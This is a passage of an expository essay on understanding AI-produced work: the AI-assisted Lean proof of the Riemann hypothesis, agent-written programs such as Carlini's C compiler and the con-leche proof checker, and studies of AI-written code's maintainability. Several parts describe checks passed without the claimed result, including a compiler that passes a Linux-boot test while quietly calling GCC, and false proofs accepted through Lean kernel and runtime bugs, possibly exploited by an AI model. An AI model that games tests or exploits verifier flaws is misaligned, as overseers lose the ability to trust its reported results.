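The sum runs over the prime powers up to some number y. Each prime power n, such as 8 or 9, contributes the logarithm of its prime multiplied by (y/n − 1). The total is roughly y log y − (1 + γ)y, where γ is about 0.577, and G(y) is the difference between the actual total and this estimate. When y is a million, the total is about 12.2 million, and the Riemann hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by less than 50.

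As in the count of primes, a zero with real part β adds to G a wave whose height grows like y^β. If the zero's imaginary part is t, the wave repeats whenever y is multiplied by e^(2π/t). If all the real parts are 1/2, every wave grows like √y. A zero with real part 3/4 would add a wave that grows like y^(3/4), which may start tiny but eventually dwarfs the others.

Suppose someone proves that G(y) never rises above y^0.55 once y is large. The y^(3/4) wave would eventually exceed that bound, because it rises again after each fall, so there can be no such zero. The argument needs no lower bound on G. In Naskręcki's account, even the upper bound has to hold only on stretches from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y. Over such a stretch y grows by a factor of √Y, so when Y is large enough, any given wave completes many full cycles.

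This picture leaves out the difficulty that several waves might cancel where it matters. The proof handles this with the Mellin transform, a standard tool that separates a function into such waves, so that each zero shows up by itself.

Alpöge and Claude's proof gives an upper bound of y^(1/2 + ε), where ε > 0 can be arbitrarily small. This rules out every zero with real part above 1/2. The symmetry used in the quasi-Riemann proof then rules out zeros in this region with real part below 1/2.

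A mathematician who has taken a graduate course in number theory could follow all of this on a blackboard. Naskręcki also separated it from the rest in Lean by making the ceiling an explicit assumption, and two kernels confirmed that the Riemann hypothesis follows from that assumption. A reader can study this part without opening the other files. The difficult part is proving the ceiling. The map relies on the complete Lean proof for that, and Naskręcki examined only some of the proof's statements individually.

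### Thirteen missing pieces

Rubinstein set out to write the argument in the style of classical number theory. He posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, both drafted with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one inequality, labelled (M), and two estimates that he proves from published theorems. (M) is an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, so it serves as the ceiling.

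Rubinstein reduced (M) to thirteen numbered hypotheses, stated in classical terms. He proved none of them outright, so he did not prove (M) itself. He also worked through the simplest case in full, which comes from the lemniscate, a figure-eight curve. Finally, he listed the published results that the Lean proof uses.

Specialists who wanted to help originally had to start with 17 million lines of code. The 265-page guide gave them a list of thirteen unproved hypotheses, so they could pick one, compare it with known theorems and look for its proof. The list also shows readers exactly which claims to take on trust. A kernel has checked the Lean code but not the guide, so someone has to make sure that the thirteen hypotheses follow from the Lean code and together imply (M).

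Progress was slower than with the quasi-Riemann proof, which combined techniques that specialists already used. The hard part of Alpöge and Claude's proof draws on several large areas, including automorphic forms (highly symmetric functions) and Galois representations (which record the symmetries of the solutions to equations). Few people know all of these areas well, and Alpöge himself did not.

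### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Other volunteers, in a project called rh-trim, tried to shrink the code by deleting whatever the final theorem never used. Jay reports that this removed about 8% at most. The trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers also found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools for it, many of them from established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib.

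Nearly all of the code was in use, so making the proof much shorter meant proving things differently. On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a version that did this. He said it took him and a few colleagues several days of all-out work, and they also used Claude. By his count, they had cut the proof from roughly 15 million lines to 76,000.

Sernau's team published two editions. The compact one has 76,000 lines. The readable one has about 300,000, with a clearer structure, documentation and a navigation guide. A lower line count is therefore not evidence that a proof has become easier to understand. The original proof took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine. According to Jay, an ordinary 12-core computer can build the new version in one or two hours. The faster build helps with understanding as well as checking, because a reader can now change a line and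 see what breaks.

The five theorems have the same wording as before. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six kernels, and all of them accepted it after five hours. The two versions use different releases of Mathlib. Sutherland compared them and found that the main definitions agree but some of the more basic ones differ. He has not formally checked that the two sets of statements are equivalent, but this omission is minor because each version has its own valid proof.

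Jay also estimated how long a written proof would now be, and got a little under 1,300 pages by scaling down from 250,000. But the 250,000 figure comes from Alpöge's joke, and the same calculation starting from 60,000 pages gives about 310.

### A determinant squeezed from both sides

The real answer turned out to be about 700. At the end of November, the number theorist Baiying Liu posted what he calls a complete written proof for the zeta function and all Dirichlet L-functions. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) follows the arrangement of Sernau's version but relies only on published mathematics and does not use the Lean code. Its introduction is also the clearest account so far of where the ceiling comes from.

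A small example shows the idea. The table with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2) has determinant 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, which is the area of the parallelogram that the rows span. That area can't exceed the product of the rows' lengths, √10 × √5, or about 7.1. The determinant of any such table of whole numbers is also a whole number, so if it isn't zero, its absolute value is at least 1, and the product of the rows' lengths must be at least 1 too.

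Suppose the lengths shrink as some unknown quantity R grows. Then R can't be too large, or the product of the lengths would fall below 1. R could still be very negative, so the proof gives an upper bound on R but no lower bound.

In the actual proof, R contains the sum over primes, and the rows come from theta lifts, operations that turn an automorphic form on one space into an automorphic form on another. The proof applies them in a long chain of m steps. Liu bounds the logarithm of the determinant from above by n(A − mR + L), where n is the number of rows, A is a large main term and L is an error. The entries are not whole numbers but are close enough to them, in a precise sense, to give a lower bound. With D for the dimension of the space and I for a second error, the two bounds combine into

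D(A − 3L) ≤ n(A − mR + L) + 2DI.

The number of rows is very nearly D. If n is set equal to D, the large term A appears on both sides and cancels, and what remains is

mR ≤ 4L + 2I.

Liu shows that, after rescaling, the errors on the right grow no faster than a tiny power of x, where x is the length of the sum over primes. Dividing by m gives the bound on R, which improves as the chain gets longer. The chain in the proof has about √x steps, and dividing by √x lowers the bound to the square-root size that the Riemann hypothesis requires, so the 1/2 in the hypothesis comes from the length of the chain. Maier reports that, according to Alpöge, making the chain that long was Claude's idea.

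That paragraph of algebra is part of the explanation, and no outsider had it two weeks earlier. It also shows what is still hard, because the cancellation works only if the main terms in the two bounds agree almost perfectly and the errors stay small along a chain of √x steps. Proving this takes up nearly all of Liu's paper. The lower bound and the preparation for it fill more than 300 pages, while getting from the ceiling to the zeros takes seven.

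At the start of December, mathematicians had a proof in Lean code that was certainly correct and Liu's 300-page prose version, which may contain mistakes. Liu used Codex and Claude for drafting, reasoning and checking, and he thanks one reader, Kaiwen Jin, for finding an error. No outside expert appears to have reviewed the paper yet, and no kernel has checked it. As with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the written argument may differ from the checked one. The risk is smaller here because Liu says which Lean version his arrangement follows, so a reader who gets stuck on a doubtful page can look up how Sernau's team handled the same point.

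### Changing the proof

A few papers that altered the argument had appeared by early December.

In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, posted on 2 December, Olga Holtz (2026) changes the step from the ceiling to the zeros, building on the Lean proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. She shows that it is enough for the ceiling to hold on average over the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, rather than on whole stretches of numbers. There are only a thousand fourth powers up to a trillion. This works because the wave that a zero produces repeats whenever y is multiplied by a fixed factor, and the ratio between neighbouring fourth powers approaches 1. The increase from 10⁴ to 11⁴ is 46%, but from 100⁴ to 101⁴ it is only 4%. Far enough out, the fourth powers are so close together, relative to the wave, that sampling at them can't miss it.

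Holtz also handles a complication that the simple picture omits. The sum in the proof leaves out about half of the primes and counts the rest double, and which primes it leaves out depends on an auxiliary number d. This brings in the zeros of a second function, whose waves have the opposite sign and might cancel the wave we are looking for. A known result, the quadratic large sieve, guarantees that some choice of d avoids this.

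Despite its title, the paper does not derive the arithmetic bound, as Holtz says in her abstract. She gives a short proof of the part people could already explain and restates the remaining estimate more neatly, but does not prove it.

Two other papers extend the theorem to other number systems. Adding √2 to the whole numbers and fractions gives one such system, and each system has its own zeta function and its own version of the Riemann hypothesis. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extends the determinant argument to a large family of these systems. Axiom Math used three deep published theorems to evaluate the main term and control the errors, and checked everything else in Lean. Liu posted a proof of a similar result, using a rather different method, on the same day, 29 November.

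A reader can't tell from these adaptations how much a person understood, because a model may have done the adapting. Axiom Math is the only author listed on its paper, and Liu used AI models in writing the account of the zeta function. Adapting a method to a new setting within nine days would normally be excellent evidence of understanding, since it requires knowing which parts of the argument depend on the old setting. A person explaining or adapting the argument in front of others, without the model, would provide better evidence.

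Talks come closer to that. On 1 December Jack Thorne, who works on automorphic forms and Galois representations, lectured on the proof in Cambridge. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. A lecturer has to decide what matters and answer questions from people who know the neighbouring fields. A kernel or a 700-page text doesn't require anyone to do either. The ceiling also depends more on Thorne's own field than on any other.

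On the day of Alpöge's release, Alessandro Maria Masullo announced his own 940-page proof, written without AI over more than a decade. It takes a different approach, so even a correct version would do little to explain why Alpöge and Claude's argument works, though it would offer another reason why the theorem is true. It does not yet offer that reason, because Masullo describes the manuscript as far from ready and knows of problems in it, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

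### Is an unread proof a proof?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that Alpöge's release is not a proof, because a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. For most of the history of mathematics, proving a new theorem meant grasping the ideas that make it true, which other people could then learn and use. Readers could also, in principle, check every step alone, so they did not have to take anyone's word for the theorem. Alpöge's release is seventeen million lines of code, which people cannot understand, build on or check in these ways.

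They grant that the proofs mathematicians write are often incomplete and full of unstated assumptions and small mistakes, and that the usual defence is that someone could turn them into formal proofs. Formal proof has therefore long been the ideal. They think the flood of AI-written formal proofs should make mathematicians ask whether formal proof was the right ideal.

Their argument is the one Tymoczko made about the four-colour theorem, with the same strengths and weaknesses. It is weak on trust, because dozens of people rebuilt the Riemann proof on their own machines, and a doubter can do the same without relying on anything Anthropic or the Lean community says. The doubter still has to trust some software, but several teams wrote the kernels independently and in different programming languages, and two of the checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false theorem. It is hard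 to argue that a referee's report on a 700-page paper gives anyone better grounds for belief. The argument is much stronger on ideas, because when the Lean files appeared, nobody could learn anything about primes from them except that the theorem holds.

De Toffoli and Duede's account fits less well with how quickly the second half changed. If a proof must be intelligible, Alpöge's files were not a proof on 20 November, yet five days of rewriting and a few more of writing turned them into something Liu could set out in chapters. The files held the ideas all along, in a form that nobody could read. It seems more useful to say that mathematicians had a proof they did not understand, and to ask how much of it they have come to understand since, than to argue over when it became a proof.

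A related dispute is whether the proof contains any new ideas. The Lean and Mathlib communities said they looked forward to explanations of the new ideas in it. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, thinks the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell. He likens Claude's approach to that of the computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching further than a person can. He recalls that Terence Tao said in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before.

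The determinant argument looks like the second of these. Its ingredients are old, but using a long chain of theta lifts to bound a sum over primes is new, and so is choosing √x as the chain's length. A search may well have produced that choice, but it is still an idea in the ordinary sense, because a mathematician can state it in a sentence and see from it where the 1/2 comes from. Nobody has yet read the other 700 pages closely enough to know whether most of them are routine for the right specialist or whether they contain two or three more ideas as good as this one.

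### Being first and being understood

Tao had already addressed the wider problem in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in summer 2026. As McBurnett quotes it, Tao wants mathematicians to care less about generating proofs, and especially about being first, and more about "proof digestion", meaning exposition, refereeing, publication and canonicalization. Canonicalization is giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof", and Tao regards it as the most valuable part of the process.

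By that measure, the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis lasted five days before Sernau's version replaced it for nearly every purpose. Liu and Holtz both built on Sernau's. Under the old customs, neither the rewriting nor the guides would earn anyone a share of the fame, because the theorem had already been proved. If AI models keep producing first proofs easily, rewriting and explaining them will be the work in short supply, and Tao's proposal amounts to rewarding it with credit, jobs and prizes.

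The case also bears on how long an author should wait before releasing a proof. Openness clearly helped, because within two weeks people outside Anthropic had mapped the argument, written it up, weakened its assumptions and extended it. Alpöge also said from the start that he expected others to simplify it massively. But the haste made extra work, mostly for volunteers. The people behind rh-trim spent days trying to shorten code that Anthropic was about to replace, and Rubinstein wrote both versions of his guide from the long original.

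If Anthropic had waited until 25 November and released Sernau's readable edition first, mathematicians would have waited five more days for certainty about something they already believed, and would have started with documented code. Thousands of published results already assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and nearly everyone in the field expected it to be true, so the proof simply made those results unconditional. Delaying the Exponential Time Hypothesis result might have hurt people, because that hypothesis was false. The Riemann announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, which led some people to suspect a commercial motive. Alpöge denies that there was one.

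## Three programs written by AI agents

The Riemann hypothesis had an exact statement long before anyone proved it, so the people checking Alpöge's files knew what the files had to prove. Most programs have no such statement, so people need some other reason to trust them. Those reasons are very different for three programs that agents wrote in 2025 and 2026. Trust in Anthropic's C compiler rests on tests, and trust in OpenAI's internal product rests on written documentation and automatic checks of how the code is organised. Con-leche, a checker for Lean proofs, comes with a theorem about what it can accept.

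### A compiler and its tests

A C compiler translates programs written in C into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini had 16 Claude agents write one from scratch in early 2026. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of Rust code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three processor families, as well as the databases SQLite and Postgres, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

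Each session began in a fresh environment with no memory of earlier ones. The agent read the notes from previous sessions, picked a problem, claimed it by saving a small text file with the task's name, and merged its changes when it finished. No agent was in charge, and most took the next obvious problem. The agents wrote 140 million tokens (fragments of words), or about 1,400 for each line of the finished compiler. A line of code usually takes about a dozen tokens, so nearly everything they wrote was discarded code, commands and reasoning. Someone who wants to know why the compiler was designed this way can consult the code, the change history and the agents' notes.

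Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment around the agents. He found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. He collected existing test suites, watched for mistakes, and added tests for the ones he saw.

Linux was harder to test because it is one enormous program that either starts or doesn't. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini used GCC, a long-established free compiler, as a reference. A script compiled a random selection of the Linux files with the new compiler and the rest, which were most of them, with GCC. If Linux worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it didn't, the script could narrow the search by recompiling some of the selected files with GCC. Halving the selection each time finds one bad file among a thousand in about ten rounds. Different agents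 could now work on different bugs, although some bugs appeared only when the new compiler handled a particular pair of files.

A trusted older program makes testing much more informative, because it supplies the right answer for inputs that nobody wrote a test for. The company with the new billing program also has a trusted older one, so it can run both on years of real invoices and compare the results. But the old program gives wrong answers when the tax rules change, which is when the engineer needs help.

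Passing a test also shows little about how a program gets its result. x86 processors start in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, which the agents never managed to shrink, so the compiler calls GCC for this part. Carlini discloses this, but a test that checks only whether Linux starts would pass either way, and anyone who saw only the test result would think the new compiler had built all of Linux.

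Near the end of the project, new features began to break old ones. Carlini added automatic tests for every change and stricter rules to stop agents from merging changes that broke existing code. This helped, but when he tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining weaknesses, new features and bug fixes still often broke working code. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do.

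Naur's group B had similar trouble when it proposed additions that ignored what the compiler could already do. Carlini's agents often wrote new code for something the program already did, and he assigned one of them to merge the duplicates. Unlike group B, they had no original author to correct them. An agent can learn from a failed test that its change broke something, but not how the existing design could have accommodated the change. Today's models are much stronger than Opus 4.6 and may get further before they reach this point.

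An expert could still make sense of the code. Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM. Lattner called the program "a competent textbook implementation" and compared it to the work of a strong undergraduate team. Specialists can absorb a textbook design quickly because they already know most of it, as they did with the quasi-Riemann proof. Carlini planned to let Claude keep working on the compiler, but there seems to be no published account of how its maintenance has gone since.

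### A million lines and a table of contents

OpenAI described a much larger program the same month. Ryan Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026) reports on an internal product with about a million lines of code, none written by hand. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the program, its tests, its documentation and even the first file of instructions for agents. Starting in late August 2025, a team of three engineers, which later grew to seven, merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes over five months. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product, which ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* describes as a data-analysis agent.

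ZenML also says the team did no human code review. Lopopolo says, less strictly, that people may review changes but don't have to, and that agents do almost all of the reviewing. The team could have read all the code. At five seconds a line, a million lines take about 1,400 hours, or roughly half the working time of three engineers over five months. The team instead spent its time making the code easy to navigate.

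The team first tried putting all its guidance for agents into one big file. The file took up room that the agents needed for the task, and it contained so many rules that none stood out. It also went out of date quickly, and no program could easily check it. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works as a table of contents, pointing to an overview of the architecture and to a folder of design documents, product specifications and reference material. For complex tasks, the team keeps a written plan with a log of progress and decisions, and finished plans stay in the folder next to current ones. Another document records a grade for each part of the product and tracks its weaknesses.

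Automatic checks test whether the documents are up to date and properly linked to one another, and other checks apply to the code. Each area of the product has the same six layers, from data types at the bottom to the user interface at the top, and code in one layer may depend only on the layers below it. If an agent breaks this rule, a check fails and prints instructions for fixing the problem. The rule also helps human readers, because an engineer who changes a screen can be sure, without reading the lower layers, that no code in them depends on it.

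Structural checks do not test whether the code does the right thing. Code that puts a tax calculation in the correct layer but rounds it wrongly passes all of them. Maintaining the documents can also hide mistakes. An agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections to them. If the code is wrong, correcting the document to match it removes the only evidence that the code was meant to do something else.

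Lopopolo also says the team organised the code mainly so that Codex could follow it, and the team accepts code that people find ugly as long as it is correct, maintainable and legible to future agents. Much of this should help people too, since a new engineer also needs a map and can't see a design discussion that took place in a chat three months earlier. But Lopopolo doesn't report testing whether a newcomer could use these files to explain or change the product.

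Codex copies patterns that already exist in the code, including bad ones, so the engineers at first spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up. They later wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents look for violations and propose repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute. This is efficient, but nobody learns much about a program that way, and the engineers probably learned more from the Friday cleanups. According to a commentary also titled *Harness Engineering*, on the website of the programmer Martin Fowler, such systems try to make a developer's experience explicit but can only partly succeed, which is consistent with Naur's view.

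Lopopolo says the team does not know how well the design will hold together over years. OpenAI does not seem to have published a follow-up, and the original report gives no figures for bugs or outages. When Naur looked at his compiler again after about ten years, other people's additions had made its original structure ineffective. Five months of work by the team that started the product is therefore weak evidence about maintenance.

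### How a false proof got past two checkers

Con-leche exists because people were no longer sure they could rely on Lean's kernel. According to Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug (one that lets a false proof through) in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. But in July 2026, Lean 4's kernel accepted Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

As de Moura explains, the bug concerned data types that contain themselves through another type, such as a tree in which every branch holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler one before using it. If part of the original definition played no role in the data, the translation dropped it and the kernel never checked it. A nonsensical expression in that part was enough to prove a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Lean normally catches such expressions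 before they reach the kernel, but this proof passed the definition to the kernel directly.

Nanoda, the independent checker, did examine that place, but the week-old version had a bug of its own that let the hidden expression through. Kumar believes this was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the bug.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI soon found several more bugs in the kernel by searching it with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and nanoda caught all of them. According to Lean's release notes, some of the bugs could also affect comparator, the program recommended for untrusted proofs. Breitner has not seen an agent exploit such a bug without someone asking it to. Even so, AI models had become very good at finding the kernel's mistakes just as people had begun to rely on it for proofs far too long to read.

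More checkers help only if their authors don't copy the same mistake. Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, follows the official kernel closely and had the same bug. Carneiro has been working for years on a proof that lean4lean is correct. The proof had not yet covered this kind of definition, and de Moura thinks that completing that part would have exposed the bug.

### What con-leche's theorem says

Breitner did not want to wait, so he first tried a checker that would justify each of its own steps. On 30 July he asked Claude to build one that interprets every Lean expression as a set. Whenever the checker replaced one expression with an equal one, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set. The method worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the checker had to carry these justifications along and do extra checks to construct them. This made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner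 eventually gave it up.

Con-leche relies on a single proof that covers every file it checks. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. The theorem is that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model assigns a set to each expression so that the rules of the logic hold for the sets. A proof of a statement becomes a member of the set that represents the statement. A false statement such as 0 = 1 becomes the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of 0 = 1. A mistake like the one in July would have made the theorem false, so Claude could not have proved it.

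People can therefore trust con-leche's algorithm without reading its code or the proof, but somebody has to read the statement of the theorem, including the definitions of "accepts" and "model". Like the specification of the sorting program, the statement leaves something out, because a checker that rejected every file would satisfy it. The evidence that con-leche is useful comes from an ordinary test, in which it accepts all of Mathlib. In Lean's public comparison of checkers, this takes con-leche 17 minutes and the official kernel 34. By the time of the Riemann proof, mathematicians were relying on con-leche.

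Readers also have to trust some set theory. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so a theorem like con-leche's has to assume something from outside, in this case that the set theory in which the model is built is consistent. Carneiro's model, which con-leche follows, uses ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, together with inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove that Lean and a set theory of this kind can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Someone who doubts Lean's logic on such a statement would therefore have to doubt the set theory as well.

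The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, which is somewhat circular. A kernel bug could in principle have let a faulty proof through, but the proof would have had to trigger that bug. Anyone worried about this can run the proof through an independent checker.

### Why there is a Rust version

The theorem is about con-leche as a mathematical function. Computers run machine code that Lean's compiler produces from that function. The machine code uses Lean's runtime, which is supporting code for tasks such as arithmetic with very large numbers. The theorem doesn't cover the compiler or the runtime.

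Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an invalid proof that Lean accepted. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. For one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The security firm's researchers had Lean compute the result both ways, which gave them a proof that an empty text equals a non-empty one. From that contradiction they proved Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel had worked correctly. The proof used an option that lets Lean rely on compiled code, and a careful reader could have spotted this in the list of axioms behind the theorem. Lean's developers closed the security hole within about three hours and removed the remaining differences between the definition and the compiled version within five days.

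Ordinary programs with correctness proofs face the same risk. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a common compression library, with large numbers of generated inputs. The tests exposed a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The bug was in Lean's runtime, which the proof did not cover.

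If a fault of this kind affected con-leche, the compiled program might accept a file that its algorithm would reject. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. Rust has its own compiler and runtime, and de Moura thinks they are very unlikely to share a bug with Lean's. Someone who runs both checkers would be misled only if the same file triggered a fault in each.

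Con-leche has also been maintained for a short time. Lean's developers are simplifying the logic that all the kernels have to implement, and Breitner is keeping con-leche up to date with each change and repairing its proof as he goes. If a change opens a hole, the proof fails, even if nobody had thought to test for it. Carlini's agents had no comparable protection for behaviour outside their tests. Breitner also understands the idea behind con-leche's proof well enough to keep adapting it, and nobody has reported that level of understanding of the compiler or OpenAI's product.

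### Reading the specification instead of the code

Programmers have wanted for decades to read a short specification and leave the code to the machine, and Con-leche is an example of this. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, points out that once the statement is right, the contents of the proof hardly matter as long as there is one. The obstacle was the effort of writing proofs. The engineers of seL4, a small operating-system core with a famous correctness proof, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. They also had to arrange the proofs carefully so that a change to the code would not force them to start again. Langley expects this to matter much less if AI models can redo the proofs.

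A specification can also explain why code works, if it describes the inside of the program as well as the result. Langley tried out AI proof-writing on a program that unpacks files in the Zstandard compression format, and illustrates the format with a table of 16 states. Five of the states stand for the letter B. In each of them, the program outputs B, then reads one or two bits to choose the next state. The five lead to states 4–7, 8–11, 12–15, 0–1 and 2–3, which together include every state from 0 to 15 exactly once. The program that packs the file therefore always has exactly one B state that leads to the state that must come next.

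In most languages, a rule like this would at best be a comment, which the next programmer might miss. Lean lets programmers write it as a statement that the computer rechecks after every change. An engineer who reads the rule understands the table much better than one who knows only that the program unpacks files correctly.

Companies already use this approach where errors have serious consequences. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes translating deployed cryptographic Rust code into Lean, where AI models prove that it matches a mathematical specification. Slides from Lean (2026) quote Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library, as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." According to the same slides, a team at Google is writing Lean specifications into the comments beside "unsafe" Rust, the parts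 of a program where Rust's usual protections don't apply. Programmers previously described the rules for such code only in prose.

The investment firm Paradigm runs a contest to rewrite a compiler so that it performs better. To qualify, a rewrite must include a valid proof of a correctness theorem whose specification the contestants cannot alter. Nobody needs to understand the new code to know that it still meets the specification. In Carlini's project, by contrast, the agents could check their changes only by running the tests.

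Cryptography, compression and compilers are good candidates because people can say precisely and fairly briefly what the program should do, which isn't true of most software. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes building a blogging site, a standard exercise for comparing programming tools, entirely in Lean. The author defines a correct site as one that passes the exercise's official test suites. Only a few properties are proved separately, so most of the site is ordinary engineering that depends on tests, even though Lean is designed for proofs.

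A billing program falls somewhere in between. Suppose three items on an invoice each carry 33.5 cents of tax. Rounding each amount first gives 34 + 34 + 34 = 102 cents, while adding them first gives 100.5, which rounds to 101. Tests catch the wrong order only if they include an invoice like this one. A specification requiring every amount on the bill to be in whole cents allows both answers. One that fixes the order of adding and rounding determines the answer for every invoice, and a proof would protect that order through all later changes to the code. But a proof can't show which order the law requires, so the engineer needs a document that states the tax rule, and that document may be out of date.

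The company could reasonably prove a handful of such rules, for example that the items always add up to the total and that no customer can see another's bills. For most of the other 150,000 lines, it would have to rely on tests and write down the reasons for choices that a future engineer might want to undo. The auditor could check the proved rules by reading a page or two, but the engineer would still have to learn how the rest of the program works before changing it.

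## Experiments on maintaining and understanding AI-written code

The engineer at the billing company could struggle with the agents' program because the code is hard for anyone to change, or because this engineer doesn't know it, even if it is good code. Researchers have measured both problems, but rarely in the same study. Most studies cover code that a person wrote with an AI tool's help, so someone was there to read, correct or reject what the tool produced. Only a few, all from 2026, cover code that agents wrote by themselves.

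### Extending a stranger's code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether AI-assisted code is harder to maintain. The experiment took place in late 2024 with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, 76 developers added a feature to a small Java website for finding recipes. About half used an AI assistant, most often GitHub Copilot, and the rest worked without one. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI. If AI assistance made code harder to maintain, the developers who received AI-assisted code should have taken longer or produced worse code.

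The developers who inherited code written with AI took a median of 136 minutes, against 173 for those who inherited code written without it, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. An automatic quality rating from 1 to 10 averaged 8.49 and 8.44 in the two groups, and the tests covered about 70% of the code in both. In the first phase, the developers with an AI assistant had finished about 31% faster, without noticeably slowing down the developers who inherited their code.

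The programs did differ in style. Developers who extended AI-assisted code more often ended up with a long condition combining several checks (18% against 3%). Those who extended code written without AI more often passed long lists of plain numbers and text between functions (26% against 8%). Both habits make code a little harder to change, and their effects seem to have roughly balanced out.

This result can't prove that AI assistance makes no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so AI-assisted code could be about a fifth slower to extend. Two thirds of the developers assigned to the second phase never submitted a valid solution, and some may have given up because the code was hard to extend. Borg and colleagues let developers in the first phase work the way they preferred, so the AI-assisted code came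 from people who liked AI tools. The website started with only about 2,500 lines of code, and each program passed to a new developer only once.

### Real projects over several months

Studies of public code repositories follow real projects for much longer, but the researchers can't decide who uses AI. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) follows 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. Each was matched with similar projects that did not adopt it, 1,380 in total, and the study compares how the two groups changed over the same months. For example, if warnings rise from 100 to 150 in a project with Cursor and from 100 to 115 in similar projects, the method attributes a 30% increase to Cursor, because 150 is about 30% more than 115.

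Warnings from programs that scan code for likely problems also rose by 30%, and a measure of code complexity rose by 42%. In the first month, the projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. This gain disappeared after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

Much of the increase seems to come from having more code. When He and colleagues accounted for how fast each project was growing, Cursor no longer had a detectable effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%. A program with 30% more warnings and 30% more code has the same number of warnings per line, but its maintainers have more to look after.

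The accumulated problems seem to explain only part of the lost speed. He and colleagues found that complexity slowed later work, but they estimate that it would have had to roughly triple to cancel Cursor's benefit, and the actual increase was far smaller. They think it highly plausible that many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Projects kept some of their extra speed in months when developers were still adjusting Cursor's settings. The comparison projects may also have used other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, which already included some AI.

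*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by GitClear that duplicated code and churn (code that developers rewrite or delete soon after adding it) increased as AI assistants spread. GitClear sells tools for measuring code, so it benefits when companies worry about code quality. The increase may also have causes other than AI. A study by He and colleagues that had a comparison group found no significant effect on duplication.

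Project size matters too. *GenAI's Hidden Cost* (Niemeyer and Wessel, 2026) examined 1,091 open-source Python projects to see whether existing trends in technical debt changed once generative AI was in wide use. Problems in the code began to accumulate faster in small and medium projects, but not in large ones. In large projects, architectural debt (problems in how the main parts fit together) fell faster than before, while design debt increased. This method can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed at the same time. Still, the contrast makes it unwise to quote one figure for all software. Large projects usually have more reviewers and stricter automatic checks, which may have protected them. By comparison, half of the Cursor projects had three contributors or fewer.

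### How long the problems last

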